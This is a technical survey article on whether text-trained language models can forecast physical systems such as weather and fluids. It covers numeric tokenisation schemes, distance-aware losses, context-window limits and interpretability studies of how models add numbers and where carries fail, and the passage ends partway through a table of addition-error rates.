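# Can language models trained on text predict physical systems? The evidence, and the doubt raised by their arithmetic errors

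## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It writes answers, essays and computer programs by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Scientists and engineers have begun to ask whether such networks are also useful for predicting tomorrow's temperatures across a continent, the swirl of a fluid behind an obstacle, the next second of a video or the path of a car.

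Language models are attractive partly because they are trained on so much data. Heneka, Nieser and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models*, observe that these models learn from trillions of words, whereas cosmologists preparing for the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, typically have only tens of thousands of simulated sky maps. They ask whether having so much more training data can make up for the change from words to measurements.

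People often doubt that language models can predict physical systems because the models make mistakes in sums with many digits when they calculate without a tool. They argue that forecasting a physical system takes far more calculation, so we should not expect a model that makes mistakes in exact arithmetic to do it well.

### How a transformer language model works

Before a model can process a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a group of digits. One widespread method of building the vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. It adds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the training text as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, usually around a hundred thousand entries. In models that also take in pictures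 or measurements, a token can be a patch of an image or of a physical field.

The model's job is to estimate the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole sequence:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For the tokens "the", "lake" and "froze", the product is the probability that a text opens with "the", times the probability of "lake" after "the", times the probability of "froze" after "the lake". The identity holds for any sequence, whether of words or of air pressures, though continuous values require probability densities instead of probabilities.

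During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the average penalty.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. An embedding table first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba). The backbone, a stack of similar blocks (24 in that model), then transforms these vectors. An output layer converts each resulting vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and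 dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The backbone's characteristic operation is attention, which brings information from other positions into the vector at each position. For every position i, the network computes three vectors, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores the relevance of position j to position i as qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of components in each query or key vector. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A mask gives every later position a weight of zero, because otherwise the model could use the token it has to predict. Another operation in each block then transforms each vector separately.

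This design matters for physical prediction because its backbone handles only vectors, and it runs the same calculation whether those vectors came from words or temperatures.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge general collection of documents. Heneka and colleagues put the usual amount at between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens. The documents need no labels, because the right answer is the next token in the document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one recent model's pretraining data as 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% were code, 35% English web pages, and 24% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A text-trained model is a transformer whose weights come from this kind of training on text and code. The text may well have included tables of measurements and the source code of simulators,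 so a text-trained model may have been exposed to physics during training.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, either on a smaller, chosen set of examples or by rewarding it for good responses. It can change all the weights or only some. A backbone is frozen when engineers keep its pretrained weights unchanged and train only small layers at its input and output. These layers, called connectors, turn measurements into vectors and back.

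### What makes a task physical

A physical prediction task is to estimate measured, continuous quantities such as temperature, velocity or position. Their values may be hidden or lie in the future. One of Heneka and colleagues' tasks is to infer six properties of a simulated universe, including its matter density, from the radio signal it would produce.

Text consists of choices from a finite list, and the list has no built-in notion of nearness. Suppose the next token in a document is "20". The training penalty depends only on the probability that the model gave to "20", and it makes no difference whether the rest went to "21" or to "90". To a weather forecaster the one is a small miss and the other a disaster. Physical scientists therefore measure error as a distance, most often by the root mean square error, or RMSE. For H measurements y and the matching forecasts ŷ,

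RMSE = √[ (1/H) × Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

A forecast that is off by one degree on each of three days has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1 degree. A forecast that is right on two days and off by three degrees on the third has the same average error, but its RMSE is about 1.7 degrees because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Text is also a one-dimensional sequence, while the atmosphere extends over latitude, longitude, height and time, with several quantities at every point. One of the simulated sky maps has 140 × 140 × 2,350 cells, or about 46 million values. Someone has to choose the order in which a sequence model processes them, and cells that are adjacent in space can end up far apart in the sequence.

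Finally, physical systems obey laws, many of them known. Fluids conserve mass, for example, so a forecast in which mass disappears is impossible, though it can still look plausible. A forecaster may also face conditions that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything it trained on, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record. Patterns learned from past data may fail in those conditions, even though the physical laws still hold.

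Long forecasts are usually made by rollout, in which the model predicts one step ahead, uses that prediction as the next input, and predicts again. A ten-day forecast with six-hour steps takes forty predictions. Language models write text the same way. In a physical rollout, each small error becomes part of the next input and can grow. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026) tests its model with rollouts, some starting from simulated data and others from laboratory measurements of mixing fluids.

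### Four things that "transfer" can mean

Someone who says that language models work for physics may have any of four things in mind.

Design transfer reuses the transformer architecture and training method of language models, but not the text. The network starts with random weights and learns only from physical data. As part of their study, Heneka and colleagues build much smaller networks with the same structure as Qwen2.5 and train them from scratch on the sky-map data.

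Weight transfer starts from weights learned from text. The same physicists also take Qwen2.5-0.5B itself, attach connectors for the radio measurements, and train the connectors on the maps. In some runs they train the backbone too.

Prompt-only forecasting uses a language model without changing its weights. For example, a user types a week of hourly temperatures into a chat window and asks the model to continue the series. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) lists prompting with written-out digits among the existing ways to apply language models to time series.

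On the tool route, the language model passes the calculation to other software. It may write a program that solves the equations or call a specialised forecaster. Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction*, an unofficial guide to a family of open models from Google, gives a simple example in which the model recognises a location in a photograph and then queries a weather service.

Success on one of these routes is little evidence of success on the others. If a transformer trained on decades of weather records forecasts well, that is evidence for the architecture, but not about what models can learn from text, because it was trained on none. On the tool route, the solver or weather service produces the numbers, so success shows that the language model can choose and operate a tool.

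Weight transfer and prompt-only forecasting are easier to confuse, since both use a text-trained model. But in weight transfer the backbone receives data through connectors instead of as digits, so a network that forecasts well this way may do badly when the same data are typed as numbers. Heneka and colleagues build on a language model but hold that such models perform poorly on numbers written as text unless trained for it. Good prompt-only forecasts also don't show that weight transfer will help. An unchanged model might continue a daily temperature cycle quite competently, yet its weights might have no lasting advantage over random weights as a starting point for training on a million examples.

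### What a claim of weight transfer needs

If a team attaches connectors to a language model, trains them on river levels and gets good forecasts, the model's training on text may be the reason. The reason may also be the network's architecture, its size, or the connectors, which learned from the river data and could be producing the forecasts by themselves. *Physics Foundation Models for Efficient Control of Fluid Flows* (2026), which concerns a network pretrained on physical equations rather than text, warns that a pretrained model can look better than a conventional one "for reasons unrelated to the representation itself".

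A random-weight control tests whether training on text improves the forecasts. Researchers run the same network again with random numbers in place of the text-trained weights, keeping the connectors, the physical data and the number of training steps the same. If the forecasts are equally good, the text contributed nothing. The control is needed because a random network can still be useful. In reservoir computing, an older technique, a fixed network mixes its inputs and only a final layer learns to interpret the result. Connectors around a random network can do much the same.

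The comparison with a random network needs care. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, attached robot-control tasks to a slice of Google's Gemma 4 31B and found that the randomised slice lacked the usual division by √d in its attention scores. That fault, rather than the missing pretraining, could have explained any failure of that network, so Bektursun added another random network with the correct scaling. Trained weights also differ from random ones in simple statistics, such as their typical size, apart from anything they encode. Roger and colleagues concede that their own comparison does not fully separate these statistical differences from the effect of what the weights encode. An early gap between the networks may also close with longer training. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) reports that for language models the benefit of an earlier round of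 training can vanish as the later round goes on.

Outperforming random weights doesn't settle whether the system is worth using, because a frozen random backbone cannot learn and is therefore a weak baseline. A physicist without a language model would train an ordinary network on the data, so the system should also be compared with such a network of similar size. What counts as similar is arguable. With a frozen backbone, Heneka and colleagues train about 27,000 connector weights while some 360 million others stay fixed. An ordinary network with 27,000 weights would match the part trained on physical data but would do far less computation per prediction. They include two networks for comparison, one with 32,000 weights and one with about a million.

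The two comparisons can give different results. A system that beats its random-weight control but loses to the purpose-built network has gained something from text, but not enough to be useful. A system that beats the purpose-built network but only ties with its control is useful, but not because of the text.

### Models that learned from more than text

Many current models have also trained on images, audio or video. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text and more than a billion images, but no audio or video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a billion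 images and over a million hours each of audio and video, but says that some of this material entered as transcripts, captions or metadata. The summaries give amounts only in broad ranges. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the summaries, gives OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Photographs and video record how objects fall, how water moves, and which objects block others from view. If a model whose training included them does well on physical data, the pictures may be the reason. *PhysiX* (2025), a simulator of physical systems, starts from weights trained on natural video. Any gain from those weights is weight transfer, but it isn't evidence about training on text.

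It also matters what the model was trained to predict. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a common setup in which image patches are mixed with text tokens, but the training loss covers only the text tokens. This trains the model to use images to predict text, but not to predict images. The models in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also learn to generate visual data, including some video paired with actions, which is much closer to predicting a physical system.

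A random-weight control cannot separate the effect of text from the effect of images, because it removes everything the model learned in pretraining. Bektursun describes Gemma 4 31B as pretrained exclusively on text, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes images in the pretraining data, so a gap between the pretrained slice and the random one cannot be attributed to text alone. Isolating the effect of text would require a text-only model of the same design and size, given the same physical training. Text-only models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B exist, but that one is thousands of times smaller than the largest open models, so its results may not apply to them.

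## How physical measurements are put into a language model

Physical data usually start as decimal numbers on a grid or in a time series, but a language model's backbone accepts only a sequence of vectors. Researchers have tried four main ways to convert the data. They write the values as digits, sort them into bins that each reuse a vocabulary entry, pass patches of values through a connector that outputs vectors, or represent each patch as a mixture of word vectors. The choice affects how much precision is lost and how large a field fits into the model.

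### Digits

Measurements can be given to a language model as text without training it further. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote out time series as text and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them.

Their forecasts depended heavily on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-3's tokenizer breaks 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and a change to one digit can change every piece, which also makes arithmetic harder. Gruver and colleagues therefore put spaces between digits, so that each becomes a separate token, and commas between time steps. They fix the number of decimals and drop the decimal point. With two decimals, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes

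"1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0"

LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separates digits, and there the added spaces made the forecasts worse.

Large values waste tokens, so the method first rescales the series so that a chosen percentile equals 1. Gruver and colleagues use a percentile below the maximum so that the input contains a few numbers with an extra digit, which give the model an example to follow when the series reaches a new high.

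The model's output is more digits. A forecaster draws perhaps 20 continuations and takes the median at each time step. The digit probabilities also give a continuous probability density. Suppose that, for a number between 0 and 1, the model gives 0.2 to a first decimal of 4, and then 0.5 to a second decimal of 7. The number 0.47 has probability 0.1, and spreading this evenly over the interval from 0.47 to 0.48 gives a density of 10. With n decimals and a probability pₖ for the interval that contains x, the general rule is

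log p(x) = log pₖ + n log 10

This format loses the decimals beyond the cutoff. Each extra decimal kept adds a token to every value, which leaves less room for history. *TOKON* (2025) rescales a series to integers that the tokenizer already holds as single tokens, which typically makes the sequence two or three times shorter.

Data that vary over both space and time need two kinds of separator. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) worked with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. They put commas between neighbouring grid points and semicolons between time steps. They converted each value to an integer between 150 and 850, so that numbers below or above that range could indicate values outside the expected range. Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for every three-digit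 number, so each grid point takes exactly one token, and the model's probabilities at that position are its forecast for that point. A line of 14 points takes 27 tokens, including 13 commas.

The conversion, with u for the measured value, is

Q = round[150 + 700 × (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)]

The temperatures 11.2, 13.7, 16.4, 19.9 and 18.3 °C span 8.7 degrees. If that range is divided into 700 integer steps, each step is 8.7 / 700, or about 0.0124 degrees.

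| Temperature (°C) | Before rounding | Integer | Converted back (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 150.00 | 150 | 11.2000 | 0 |
| 13.7 | 351.15 | 351 | 13.6981 | 0.0019 |
| 16.4 | 568.39 | 568 | 16.3951 | 0.0049 |
| 19.9 | 850.00 | 850 | 19.9000 | 0 |
| 18.3 | 721.26 | 721 | 18.2967 | 0.0033 |

The RMSE from rounding is about 0.003 degrees, and no value in this range can be off by more than half a step, or 0.006 degrees. These errors are much smaller than a tenth of a degree, the precision to which an ordinary weather station reports. The step grows with the range, however, so a global map from −60 to 45 °C has steps of 0.15 degrees and errors of up to 0.075 degrees. That is still small compared with the error of most forecasts.

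Choosing the range is a bigger practical difficulty. Bao and colleagues take the minimum and maximum over the whole solution, including the part the model has to predict. This matters little for them because their equations keep the values within known limits. A weather forecaster doesn't know next week's maximum and would have to choose a range wide enough to include it.

### Bins that replace words

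The second method uses a "word" for each range of values instead of writing values in digits. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) divides a series by s, the average absolute value of its known part, and sorts the results into 4,094 bins of equal width between −15 and 15. These bins and two control tokens form the model's vocabulary. The model outputs a probability for each bin, and software samples a bin and multiplies its central value by s. The main Chronos models start from random weights, so they are a case of design transfer.

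In the original units, neighbouring bins are 30s / 4,093 apart, so the precision depends on where zero is. For a town with temperatures around 15 °C, s is about 15 and the bins are 0.11 degrees apart. In kelvin, the same temperatures are around 288 and the bins are 2.1 degrees apart, so much of the daily cycle would fall into a few bins. Ansari and colleagues suggest a different normalisation for series like this, which vary little around a large average.

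Values can also lie outside the range the model can represent. If a rain gauge records 1 on every twentieth day and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.05. The highest value the model can represent is then 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, so it can never forecast a rainy day correctly. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) treats the binning as lossy compression to log₂ B bits per token for B bins, or about 12 bits here. It finds that the loss is concentrated in rare, extreme returns, which fall into a few outer bins. The equivalent extremes in physical data would be floods and heatwaves.

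Adding bins has a drawback, because each bin then has fewer training examples. When Ansari and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of Chronos, its point forecasts improved modestly, but its score for probabilistic forecasts improved at first and then got worse. Chronos also discards the date and time of day, so it has to infer a daily or yearly cycle from the values alone.

Roger and colleagues apply binning to a text-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. They normalise each series, divide the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 bins, and assign them to the first 1,024 tokens in the model's existing vocabulary. Each bin therefore starts with a vector that the model learned for a piece of text. Neighbouring bins may not start with similar vectors, so the model has to learn their order from training on time series.

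### Patches through connectors

A connector bypasses the vocabulary. In the sky-map experiments, Heneka and colleagues cut each slice of a map into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. One trained layer multiplies the 196 values in a patch by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and produces a vector of 896 numbers for the backbone. One special token marks the end of each row of patches, and another marks the end of each slice.

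Twelve slices of 140 × 140 pixels hold 235,200 values. Written as three-digit integers with separators, these values would take about 470,000 tokens, but Qwen2.5-0.5B accepts at most 32,768. Dividing the slices into patches reduces the input to 1,200 positions plus the markers. Heneka and colleagues call writing numbers as text "hugely inefficient" for this reason.

This method doesn't round values to bins or digits, and 896 numbers are enough to preserve 196 values. It preserves the spatial arrangement less well. Two pixels on either side of a patch boundary enter through different vectors, and patches that touch vertically are ten or so positions apart in the sequence, so the backbone has to reconstruct these relations through attention. Connectors also need training data, so someone who can only type into a chat window can't use this method.

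### Patches as mixtures of word vectors

A connector can produce vectors unlike any that the language model processed during its training on text. Time-LLM, an earlier forecasting method described by Ansari and colleagues, is designed to prevent this by relating each patch to a set of vectors derived from words. It then feeds the results to a frozen language model, along with a written description of the task.

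*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the procedure. The method normalises a series, cuts it into patches of 32 values, and uses a small network to turn each patch into a vector. It also uses principal component analysis to reduce the language model's embedding table to a much smaller set of representative word vectors. An attention step then takes each patch vector as the query and the word vectors as the keys and values, so the patch becomes a weighted sum of word vectors. A steep rise in temperature might give a large weight to one group of word vectors and a fall to another, though nobody needs to specify which words these are.

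The patch affects the result only through the weights, so two patches with the same weights give the frozen language model identical inputs. The advantage is that the model receives vectors built from material it has processed before. Researchers disagree about whether this really matches the data to language. Qiu and colleagues cite critics who call it "pseudo-alignment", meaning that the vectors may land in the right region without having any useful connection to the words.

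### Turning the output back into measurements

When measurements are encoded as digits or bins, the output layer gives a probability for each token, so the forecast can represent any shape of uncertainty. For example, if a storm will pass either north or south of a town, the wind forecast can have two separate peaks.

Roger and colleagues keep the probabilities over bins but train the model on quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. Adding up the bin probabilities from the lowest bin upward shows where the total reaches 0.9. For a quantile level τ, an outcome y and a predicted quantile q, the penalty is

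τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, the penalty is 1.8 for an outcome two degrees above the prediction q and 0.2 for an outcome two degrees below it. The average penalty is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below q. The penalty grows with the size of the miss, unlike the usual training penalty for text.

For estimating the six properties of a simulated universe, Heneka and colleagues instead have the output connector produce the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, or bell curve. That takes 27 numbers: six means, six for the spread of each estimate and 15 for how the errors vary together. For a single quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the training loss is

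½ × [(y − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²]

A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term, so the expected loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the model's errors. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so for the storm it would centre on a track through the town, which the storm doesn't follow in either outcome.

Whole patches require a more flexible method because their pixels depend on one another. Heneka and colleagues add a convolutional network with 490,000 weights that gradually turns random noise into a patch, guided by the backbone's output. Some of the forecasting therefore happens outside the language model.

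### Why 499 and 500 are strangers

The standard training penalty for text, called cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If that token is 500, a model that gives a probability of 0.1 to 500 and 0.9 to 499 receives the same penalty as one that gives 0.1 to 500 and 0.9 to 150. In the temperature example above, the first model's favoured answer is off by about 0.01 degrees and the second's by more than four degrees.

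Training doesn't correct this imbalance directly. Each update lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, so it lowers the score of 499 in the first model as much as it lowers the score of 150 in the second. Other ways of splitting numbers don't help much. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799 and $800, which share no tokens under a standard tokenizer.

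A model can still learn which numbers are close. Measurements are noisy, so similar histories in the training data are sometimes followed by 499 and sometimes by 500, and the best forecast gives some probability to each. Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos, trained with cross-entropy, spreads probability over neighbouring bins without any instruction to do so. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) also defends cross-entropy as a valid way to train number prediction. The main drawback is probably the amount of data needed, because the model has to learn the order of the numbers from examples, and there may be too few for rarely used bins.

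### Encodings and losses that respect distance

One remedy is xVal (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), an encoding designed for scientific data that uses a single placeholder token for every number. Software multiplies the placeholder's vector by the number, so 499 and 500 enter the model as almost the same vector. A separate output layer produces numbers directly and is trained to minimise their squared error.

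Golkar and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on surface temperatures from 60 to 90 locations and had them predict the next time step. On normalised temperatures, xVal's mean squared error was 0.0043. An encoding that split each number into tokens for a sign, three digits and an exponent had an error of 0.052, about twelve times as large. Another text-style encoding, which gave every possible combination of sign, digits and exponent its own token, had an error of 0.0045, and its difference from xVal is smaller than xVal's variation between runs. Most of the twelvefold reduction in error therefore seems to come from using one token per number, which also made the sequences much shorter, and little of it from xVal's continuous encoding. xVal does have a practical advantage, since it needs one vocabulary entry instead of 28,800 and trained in about half the time.

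Continuity mattered more on unfamiliar values. In simulations of planetary orbits, the models had to infer orbit sizes that fell in a range missing from the training data. The squared error was 0.00016 with xVal and 0.0041 with the best text encoding. Most of the text-encoded models gave only answers that had appeared in the training data. On familiar orbit sizes, however, xVal's error was more than ten times that of the best text encodings. xVal also did worse on planetary mass, which no encoding predicted well. Golkar and colleagues suspect that several masses were plausible in each case, which a single output number cannot express.

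The encoding also has a limited range. Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, so multiplying a vector by 50 has nearly the same effect as multiplying it by 100. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) gives the usable range as −5 to 5.

Their own remedy keeps ordinary number tokens and changes the loss. The Number Token Loss adds up the distance of each number token v from the correct value y, weighted by the model's probability for that token:

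loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ p(v) × |y − v|

The factor λ is 0.3 by default. In the example above, the sum is 0.9 for the model that favours 499 and 315 for the one that favours 150. An earlier variant compared y with the model's average prediction, as does the method in *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025). That comparison is flawed on its own, because a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8 gets a perfect score when the answer is 4.

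Zausinger and colleagues tested the loss on T5, a text-trained model from Google, using millions of mathematics questions. The share of exact answers rose from 64% to 75% on familiar types of question and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. The addition made the loss computation about 1% slower. In October 2026, *HouseholdBench* reported that adding the same loss to fine-tuning improved predictions of numbers and probabilities in household economics. Neither study involved a physical system.

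The benefit also depends on the tokenizer. If each digit is a token, the model predicts the second digit given the correct first one. Suppose the answer is 500. A model that leans towards 499 and one that leans towards 400 both make their mistake at the first digit, by giving 4 a higher probability than 5, and receive the same penalty for it.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, drop distance from the loss. They point out that digits in text often serve as labels, as in addresses and dates, and that the digit vectors inside language models have only a weak numerical order. Their loss concentrates probability on the correct digit, and also handles decimals. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, they report more correct answers and smaller numerical errors than with the Number Token Loss. If a loss that doesn't use distance can reduce numerical errors further, some of the earlier gain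 may have come from the extra emphasis on number tokens.

These results may not carry over to forecasting, where several outcomes are possible, because a mathematics problem has only one right answer. Suppose 480, 500 and 520 are equally likely. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns each a probability of one third, but the distance term is lowest when the model puts all the probability on 500, so adding that term encourages overconfidence. The quantile penalty takes distance into account without encouraging overconfidence, so it is better suited to uncertain physical quantities.

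### How many tokens the weather takes

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, describes the atmosphere on a grid of 721 × 1,440 (1,038,240) points, spaced every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude. Each point has 227 variables, made up of six quantities at each of 37 heights and five at the surface. One global state therefore contains 235,680,480 values.

The table counts the tokens for a single moment, with one token per value and one separator after each. Small experiments often use the coarse grid of 32 × 64 points.

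| Grid | Variables | Values | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 721 × 1,440 | 227 | 235,680,480 | 471 million |
| 721 × 1,440 | 1 | 1,038,240 | 2.1 million |
| 32 × 64 | 227 | 464,896 | 930,000 |
| 32 × 64 | 1 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

A model's context window is the longest sequence it can process at once. Commercial models with windows of a million tokens have been available since 2024. The full state would fill 471 such windows, and a forecast needs room for at least one state as input and another as output. Even the temperature at a single height on the fine grid doesn't fit in one window. On the coarse grid, a million tokens hold 244 maps of one variable, or about two months at six-hour intervals. But each point on that grid stands for about 500 points on the fine one, and the points are some 600 kilometres apart at the equator, so a hurricane can fall between them.

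Dividing the fine grid into squares of 14 × 14 points covers the globe in 5,356 patches, which would fit even into Qwen2.5-0.5B's context window. But if each patch includes all 227 variables, the connector has to compress 44,492 values into a vector of 896 numbers, which will probably lose fine detail. Giving each variable its own patches avoids this compression but brings the total back up to 1.2 million positions.

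## How language models do arithmetic and where they fail

When a language model answers a sum directly, it computes each token of the answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it first writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, each token of the working gets its own pass, and the model can refer back to what it has written. If it writes a program instead, the computer that runs the program does the sum. Scores differ so much between these three methods that an arithmetic score means little unless we know which method the model used. Most studies of what happens inside the models look at direct answers, because the whole calculation then has to take place in the model's vectors.

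### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2-XL, an older text-trained model with 48 layers, calculates small sums rather than recalling memorised answers. Memorising them would be possible in principle, because whole numbers up to a few hundred often have their own tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then converted the vectors at intermediate layers into answers. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one, so the model approaches the result in stages.

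The model's scores for the possible answers, plotted along the number line, look like a few waves added together. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. A wave with a period of 10 raises the scores of all numbers with a particular last digit. Waves with long periods raise the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size. In 15 + 93, both numbers are odd, so the answer is even, and the last digits 5 and 3 give a last digit of 8. That leaves 98, 108, 118 and so on, and a rough estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out 108.

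These periodic components are called Fourier features. The feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately, mostly supply the estimate of size, and the attention layers mostly supply the remainders. Accuracy did not fall when Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the attention layers or the short waves from the feed-forward layers.

They also ran something close to a random-weight control, training the same network on sums but starting from random weights. It developed only the long waves and was less accurate. When they gave the randomly initialized network the embedding table of a text-trained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums. Training on text had therefore produced number vectors that were useful for addition, though the sums involved only small whole numbers.

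Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the number vectors more exactly. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They modelled the vector for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

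The list has nine entries. The first grows steadily with a, and each cosine and sine pair completes a circle every time a increases by T, so together they trace a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

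To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model sums with the wrong first number and replaced the vector for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real vector for the right number. The helix explained other tasks less well. For whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, a purely statistical summary of the vectors with the same number of components did better, so the vectors probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

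Some researchers doubt that the models follow one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argued that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. None of these heuristics is reliable alone, but together they raise the score of the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same three models and concluded that they add by rotating helices. The two accounts may be less opposed than they sound. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, layer 33 raises the scores of all the even numbers when the answer is even, which is both a crude heuristic and one of the waves. The researchers disagree about whether such parts amount to an algorithm.

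### How a carry slips

Longer sums often involve carries, which are awkward for a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps. People add from the right, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. For example, 4,738 + 5,261 is 9,999, but 4,738 + 5,262 is 10,000, so the model has to account for the last column to get the first digit right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. Their explanation is that the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. For a given column it is

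Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the answer, 651, starts with a 6.

In this account the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate will almost never reach 2 when Φ = 1.51, but it will about a third of the time when Φ = 1.98, and the model then writes a digit that is too large by one. Errors should therefore occur mostly where Φ is close to a whole number, which is what Wen and colleagues observed. The vectors change smoothly with Φ, and those that produce wrong answers lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

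They also trained probes, small classifiers that estimate a quantity from a model's vectors. A probe could often recover the correct digit from the same vector that led the model to write the wrong one. By comparing the probes' estimates of the column sum and the carry potential, they corrected many of the errors as the model was writing. In these cases the model had computed the necessary information but lost it in the last step, when it had to convert a continuous value into a single digit.

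### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, February 2026) is the most systematic study of addition in commercial models. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are already out of date, but the kinds of error it reports are of more lasting interest.

They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, giving each model 10,000 sums. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This ruled out visible working, but they don't state how much hidden reasoning the models did before replying. The marking was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any number in it matched the sum.

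Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which would very rarely happen by chance.

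In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 11 + 19, it might write 20 instead of 30. These errors occur in columns where the carry potential is just below or just above 1, which agrees with what Wen and colleagues found in a much smaller model.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|
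| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

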